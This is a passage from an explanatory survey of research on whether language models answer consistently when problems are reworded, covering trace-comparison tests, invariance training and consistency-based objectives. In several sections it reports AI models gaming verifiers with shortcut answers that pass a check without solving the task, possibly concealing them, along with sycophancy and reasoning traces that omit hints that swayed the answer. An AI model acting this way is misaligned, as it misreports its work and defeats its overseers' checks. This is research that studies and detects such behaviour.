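They also tested whether the supposed leftover text mattered. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. But if these steps tend to come late, cutting there also leaves more of the reasoning intact. Replacing their text is a better test. This changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighboring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Much of this text therefore probably had little influence on the answer.

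Even when a model commits to an answer early, the steps before that point may have produced the answer. Li and colleagues found that written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where alignment was lowest, though this result depended heavily on the planning benchmark.

### When a divergence is a warning

When someone reads traces to check a model, the importance of a difference between two versions depends on where it occurs and whether it can change the answer.

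| Difference between the traces | How to treat it | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Two valid methods, mixed in the same proportions when each prompt is rerun | Not a warning | Nothing further, unless accuracy differs |
| Extra or different text after the model has settled on its answer | Usually not a warning | Replace that text and see whether the answer changes |
| A step in one trace that the problem doesn't support, even with a right answer | A warning, especially on problems that are hard for the model | Correct the step and continue from it |
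| A standard or fact that the model applies to only one version | A warning | Put the same argument into the other trace |

An unsupported step deserves attention even if the answer is right, because the same mistake could lead to a wrong answer on another problem. In the iGSM experiment, about two-thirds of invalid traces on the longest problems ended in a wrong answer. The last row covers cases like the river and the salt flat, where the model changed its argument to keep its answer.

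A researcher can test whether a difference between two traces affects the answer by copying it from one trace to the other. Suppose a model usually solves Mia's problem but often fails Omar's, and the traces first differ at the second step. The researcher replaces the second step in one of Mia's traces with the second step from one of Omar's failed traces, changing the names to match Mia's problem. The researcher then deletes everything after that step and has the model continue from there many times. For comparison, the model also continues many times from Mia's original second step and from a rewording that keeps its meaning.

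If the answer is right in 45 of 50 continuations from Mia's own step and 35 of 50 from Omar's, the 20-point difference is about 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. If the harmless rewording also gives about 45 right answers, the content of Omar's step is probably responsible. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes related methods that restart the reasoning from different steps and compare the resulting answers.

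If moving the step makes no difference, the cause may be how the model read the problem, or an influence that neither trace mentions. Jia and colleagues examined questions where a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer. They found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so in only 54.3%. Because traces can omit such influences, the researcher has to vary the prompt itself to find them, for example by removing the hint.

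These tests require reading and editing the model's reasoning. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because the reasoning text of those models isn't public. Outside users of closed models can still restate a problem, rerun each version, and ask for a different quantity in the same problem, but they usually can't test whether a particular step produced the answer.

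## Training and prompting for answers that do not depend on wording

A developer who finds that a model's answers depend on wording can train the model further or change the prompts it receives. But training can also cause this dependence, by rewarding a model for relying on details unrelated to a problem's structure.

### A rule or a list of trains

Developers train many reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. The model learns whatever passes the check, which may not be what the developers wanted.

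Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for such shortcuts in puzzles about trains. The prompt describes the cars and direction of several trains, and the model has to write a logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could answer that a train goes east if it has a red car, or it could just state that train 0 goes east. If a program checks only whether the answer sorts these two trains correctly, it accepts both answers.

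Isomorphic Perturbation Testing adds a second check. A program renames the trains and cars throughout the problem but keeps their colors and other properties.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| Train 0 goes east | Passes | Fails |

The model answers once, and the program checks that answer twice. Chance can't make the two results differ, so the test needs no resampling baseline.

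Renaming doesn't catch every shortcut. A model could list each eastbound train by the colors and lengths of its cars instead of by name, and the list would still work after the renaming. Checking the answer on new trains would be more likely to expose this shortcut.

Helff and colleagues ran 16 model set-ups on 1,000 of these tasks. The table shows nine of the set-ups. The first column of figures gives the average of the published accuracies for four levels of difficulty. These accuracies count only answers that passed with the new names.

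| Model | Valid rules | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 80% | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 39% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 45% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat | 60% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 |

None of the eight comparison models, which include GPT-4o and three Ministral models, took a shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. The results fit that conclusion, but the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and three of the eight set-ups they classed as trained this way also took no shortcuts. GPT-5 nano accounted for almost three-quarters of the shortcuts. The Olmo models allow a cleaner comparison because they come from an open project that publishes its training method. Olmo 3 32B took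 no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, took 13.

GPT-5-mini produced about 250 more valid rules at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but also 84 more shortcuts. When the extra effort changed the outcome, it was therefore usually productive.

The shortcuts could still badly distort a ranking. On the hardest 250 tasks, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule for 3% and took a shortcut on 74%. With only the first check, it would have scored 77%, ahead of GPT-5's 50%.

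To test whether the check itself causes models to take shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded on the original task and the other on the renamed task. In the first copy, the rewards from the two checks diverged after about 250 steps and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by the end. In the second, they stayed close. This is the strongest evidence in the study, although it comes from one small model and one run of each kind. It shows that the second copy took no shortcuts, but not that it found more rules.

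### Whether the instructions allowed a list

Models that answered with a bare list of eastbound trains broke the task's instructions. The tasks come from the benchmark in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). In its printed example, the model is told that a train's direction depends on its composition and must give a single rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", where the body states the conditions. A bare list has no body and ignores the composition.

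GPT-5 sometimes gave a different kind of list, in which a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or any other car named in the list. This rule has the required form and uses only the permitted vocabulary, and which cars a train contains is arguably part of its composition. Under the instructions, the model should aim for the shortest correct rule, which discourages a long list but doesn't forbid one. They don't include a requirement that the rule work for other trains.

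Helff and colleagues suspect that training pushed the model to conceal the shortcut in this second kind of list. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 failed to find a pattern and wrote the best answer it could in the required format. They couldn't see its reasoning, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, the answer contains no general rule, so the renaming test correctly rejects it.

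### More consistent, with almost the same gap

Another approach is to train a model on the procedure for solving a problem. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, trained two small models to solve GSM8K problems by writing Python programs. If only the numbers in a problem change, the program should stay the same apart from its inputs. In one version of the training, they also replaced the names and numbers with labeled variables, such as "alice_books" for the number of books Alice has.

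The models were tested on 1,121 problems, with about six versions of each that used new numbers. The table shows the results before and after training with labeled variables. Training on the ordinary text gave nearly the same results.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% → 88.2% | 58.2% → 60.9% |
| Average accuracy on new versions | 69.2% → 74.6% | 49.6% → 53.7% |
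| Gap in points | 14.4 → 13.7 | 8.5 → 7.2 |
| Families with the original right and a new version wrong | 431 → 212 | 416 → 272 |
| Families wrong in every version | 20 → 48 | 158 → 204 |

The models became much more consistent, but the gap in accuracy between original and new versions hardly closed. This can happen because family consistency rises when errors are concentrated in fewer families, as they were with the reworded theorems, even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose there are ten families, each with an original and five new versions, and a model solves every original but misses one new version in each family. Its accuracy on the new versions is 80%, the gap is 20 points, and it solves no family completely. If the same ten errors all fall in two families, the accuracy and the gap are the same, but the model solves eight families completely.

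In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, training made Llama more correct as well as more consistent. Its accuracy rose by about five points on both the originals and the new versions, so the difference between them barely changed. The published counts also imply that the share of families it solved completely rose from about 45% to about 69%. That is roughly 270 more families, compared with 28 more that it got wrong in every version. Zhou and colleagues call their result "consistency without correctness" and argue that the models learned to fail in the same way every time, which is true of some families.

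Much of the remaining gap may come from unrounded answers rather than faulty reasoning. New numbers often produce fractions where the answer must be a whole number, such as the minimum number of books to buy. Rounding the answers automatically raised the trained Llama's accuracy on the new versions from 74.6% to 83.1%, about five points below its score on the originals. The family counts in the table already include this rounding. About 8% of the new GSM8K versions also have wrong official answers. Zhou and colleagues found that removing these changed the gaps only modestly, but a wrong official answer could still make a model that solved every version in a family correctly appear to fail consistently.

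The improvement didn't carry over when the trained Llama model reasoned in words instead of code. It solved the original but missed a new version in 584 families, compared with 611 before training. On harder problems from MATH, the same count went from 139 to 141. The model had learned to write reliable programs for grade-school problems, but it hadn't learned to ignore changes in a problem generally.

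### Finding where a rewrite leads the model astray

A developer can concentrate training on the kinds of restatement that cause errors. *Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* (Arraf, Guy and Radinsky, 2026) does this with reasoning graphs. The model answers a question and five rewrites of it twice each, producing 12 reasoning traces. A program labels each step in the traces by its operation and variables, then merges matching steps into one graph.

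For Mia's problem, most traces might go from "4 × 6 = 24" to "24 − 5 = 19", but a few might go from the same first step to "24 − 6 = 18", subtracting the size of a box. The first step is recoverable because at least one route from it leads to the right answer, while "24 − 6" is irrecoverable because no route from it does. A trace that moves from the first step to "24 − 6" therefore crosses what Arraf and colleagues call the solution boundary. They train a second program to predict which rewrites will push the model across this boundary, and build training examples from those rewrites. The model is then trained on pairs of responses to make it more likely to give the better one.

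Each test used a benchmark that they had left out of the training. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training | Big-Math | MMLU-Pro | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 76.5% | 85.9% |
| Random rewrites | 70.5% | 77.2% | 86.0% |
| Targeted rewrites | 74.8% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Targeted rewrites helped more than random ones, including for the three open models in the study. Arraf and colleagues also put 200 of their examples into GPT-5.2's prompt, which raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, from 35.4% to 38.1%.

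These are all accuracy figures, and a model can become more accurate on ordinary questions without becoming more consistent, so they don't show how much its answers still depend on wording. The boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable steps is also less certain than it sounds. If the model recovers from a step 70% of the time, but only one of the 12 traces passes through it, there is a 30% chance that the method will wrongly label that step irrecoverable. More traces per version would fix this but require more computation.

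### Practicing on some relations and testing on others

Jiang and Zhai tested whether consistency carries over to new wording. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordered lists of people or objects, using relations such as "taller" or "more senior" but leaving out "in front of" and "behind". They compared supervised training, in which the model learns from examples with the right answers, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model answers each prompt several times, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average.

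| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Supervised training | 56.4% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 81.2% | 75.1% | 73.3% |

After supervised training, the model scored perfectly on the relations the training covered but barely improved on "in front of" and "behind". GRPO improved the model enough to match an untrained one three times its size. Across nine relations that shared no wording with the training set, it raised invariance from 59.9% to 82.1%. The two methods used different data and different amounts of computing, so Jiang and Zhai don't claim that GRPO is better in general.

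The GRPO training used lists of 16 to 128 people, and the improvement did not extend to longer lists. On lists of 256 or more, the model's two answers agreed less often than expected by chance, given how often it answered "yes" or "no".

GRPO also widened the gap between the model's consistency on repeated prompts and its invariance to rewritten ones, from 7.5 points to 20.4. The trained model gave the same answer to a repeated prompt 93.7% of the time, up from 64.8%. An erratic model changes its answer even when the prompt stays the same, which hides the effect of wording. Training made the model steadier and that effect easier to see, so the wider gap doesn't mean that wording had begun to matter more.

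Jiang and Zhai also meant to reward agreement between versions by adding a bonus when an answer matched the model's answers to the other versions. The bonus had no effect because of how GRPO scales rewards. For each group of answers to a prompt, GRPO subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. When a group has only two possible rewards, this cancels out the size of the difference between them. For example, suppose three of four answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets 0.577 and the wrong one gets −1.732. If the bonus raises the reward for right answers to 1.2, the average becomes 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.520, but the results are the same.

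They then changed the calculation so that the bonus could have an effect. The bonus raised invariance by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another. Repeating the training with a different random seed moved invariance by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so the bonus made no clear difference. On nearly every problem where the model's answers varied, the majority answer was correct, so rewarding agreement pushed the model in the same direction as rewarding correctness.

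### Rewriting the problem for the model

If a model's answers depend on wording, a user can try to find wording it handles well. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight models with 1,064 problems in math, logic and code. A language model rewrote each problem in three ways: by spelling out the subgoals, by recasting the problem as a different kind of task, and by removing surface detail.

On average, the models solved 56.0% of the original problems, and 83.6% when solving either the original or any of its rewrites counted as a success. The second figure is a ceiling, because picking the rewrite that works requires already knowing the answer. Models also had at least six chances at each problem. If wording had no effect and errors were independent, a model with a 50% chance on each version would still get at least one of six right 98% of the time.

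Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the gain comes from extra chances, using GPT-4o-mini.

| A problem counts as solved if the model solves | Share solved |
|---|---|
| The original, in one attempt | 43.7% |
| The original, in any of three attempts | 50.3% |
| The original, in any of six attempts | 54.8% |
| The original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original or any of a fixed set of rewrites | 76.0% |

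Making six attempts at the original problem produces about a third of the 32-point gain from the fixed set of rewrites, and using free paraphrases produces about half. The other half seems to depend on the kind of rewriting. However, spelling out a problem's subgoals is part of solving it, so the model that wrote the rewrites may have done part of the solving.

Some rewrites may also have cleared up an ambiguity. One coding problem was to write a function that adds a tuple to a list. GPT-4o-mini wrote one that changed the existing list, which failed the test. After the problem was reworded as a question about what the list should look like afterward, the model returned a new list and passed. The original wording allowed either reading, so the first answer wasn't necessarily a mistake in reasoning.

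For a realistic estimate, Zhang and colleagues used the first set of problems to write a fixed rule that matched each type of problem with the rewrite that had helped it most. GPT-4o then applied the rule to 1,064 new problems without seeing the answers. It rewrote 18.7% of them, and the solvers' accuracy rose by 11.0 points on those and by 2.0 points over all the problems. Much of the average gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 31.2 points on the rewritten problems, while GPT-5-mini gained 2.0.

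When GPT-4o chose the rewrites without the rule, accuracy on the problems it rewrote fell by 5.6 points. Random choices changed it by 0.8 points. These comparison figures are less reliable than the ones for the rule. For example, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.0 point on the one-fifth of problems that GPT-4o rewrote without the rule. That should lower its overall score by about 0.2 points, but the reported overall loss is 6.7 points.

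The fixed rule can make a model more accurate, but it works because the model's answers depend on wording. A model that used the same procedure however a problem was worded would gain much less from the rule.

### The case for rewarding agreement

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose tackling that dependence in training. They argue that developers usually score each answer separately, and that this can't detect failures that appear only when someone compares answers. Their remedy is to add a consistency score to the usual training objective:

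objective = usual score + *λ* × average of *φ*

Here *φ* is 0 if the model's answers to related prompts are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and *λ* is the weight given to consistency. The answers to Mia's problem and Omar's are consistent when they are equal. If the new version changes the numbers, the answers are consistent when they differ in the way the new numbers require, like 19 and 47.

Consistency is an attractive target because it can be checked without an answer key. Seeing that two answers conflict is often easier than working out which is right, so a language model could do much of the checking. Pres and colleagues propose applying the same idea to several problems at once, including sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) and written reasoning that misstates how the model reached its answer.

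But a model that answers 14 both times gets the same consistency score as one that answers 19 both times. Pres and colleagues recognize that a model could also satisfy *φ* with useless answers, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore keep the usual score in the objective, or suggest limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier behavior. They also expect that too much consistency could make a model rigid where context should matter, but leave open how often this would happen.

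Suppose a model answers five versions of a yes/no question, its errors are independent, and training pushes it toward the majority answer. If it has a 70% chance of being right on each version, the majority is right 84% of the time. If it has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Without an answer key, training for agreement would therefore raise accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lower it on questions it usually gets wrong.

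Jiang and Zhai switched off four of Qwen3-8B's attention heads, small components that pass information between words. Agreement between the original and rewritten versions (invariance) rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the originals and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the rewrites.

Africa and Mani (2026) studied the risk on a larger scale at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models to misbehave in four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table covers the five kinds in which a model learns from its own selected or revised answers.

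| Fault | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Gaming the scoring of a task | 63% |
| Broad misbehavior learned from narrow bad examples | 72% |
| Relying on an irrelevant cue | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% |

The last fault is sycophancy, such as confirming a user's suggestion that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Consistency training usually made this worse. Africa and Mani suggest that such training removes faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that are stable. Their direct evidence is that answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for gaming as for sycophancy. This is weak evidence because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to different wordings.

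In a control experiment, models were trained on one of their own answers to each prompt, with no selection for consistency. Gaming fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy hardly changed. Some of the benefit therefore came from additional training on the model's own text, not from selecting for consistency.

The increase in sycophancy also depends on the starting model. These models were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned to repeat were often sycophantic too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increase averaged 19.8 points for the base model and disappeared in the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. An ordinary developer is more likely to start from a model like the second. The result for irrelevant cues matters more for restated problems. In that test, models had learned to associate the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews with certain ratings, and the five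 methods were as likely to increase that reliance on a surface detail as to reduce it.

For math and logic problems, developers usually have correct answers to train on, so they don't have to rely on agreement. Jiang and Zhai's experiments suggest that agreement adds little when correct answers are available. The proposal is more useful for problems without known answers, but consistent errors are also harder to notice there.

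### Training on the test itself

Restated problems are a useful test partly because they catch shortcuts that a developer didn't anticipate. If the developer trains the model on the same kinds of restatement, a high score shows that the training worked on those kinds, but it is much weaker evidence that the model follows the same procedure however a problem is worded.

An accident in the work of Jiang and Zhai shows that a model can answer consistently without doing the reasoning a problem is meant to test. An early version of their program listed people's names in the order they stood in, so a model could read the answer from the list and ignore the comparisons. Rewriting the comparisons left the list in order, so the shortcut worked on both versions of a problem. After supervised training on these prompts, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 99.9% of pairs, and nearly all of them were correct.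 When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62.3% on the originals and 66.1% on the rewritten versions, a few points above the untrained model.

The same problem would arise with written reasoning. Pres and colleagues suggest training a model so that its answer changes when someone alters the factors its reasoning names as decisive. That could make the reasoning more faithful. But researchers use the same kind of change to measure faithfulness, so they would need a different test to find out whether the training had worked.

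Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some kinds of restatement out of training, as Jiang and Zhai did with "in front of" and "behind". Putting new names or numbers into a familiar template is not enough, because a shortcut that works for one set usually works for the next. The held-out restatements have to differ in a way that would make the shortcuts a model might have learned in training fail.
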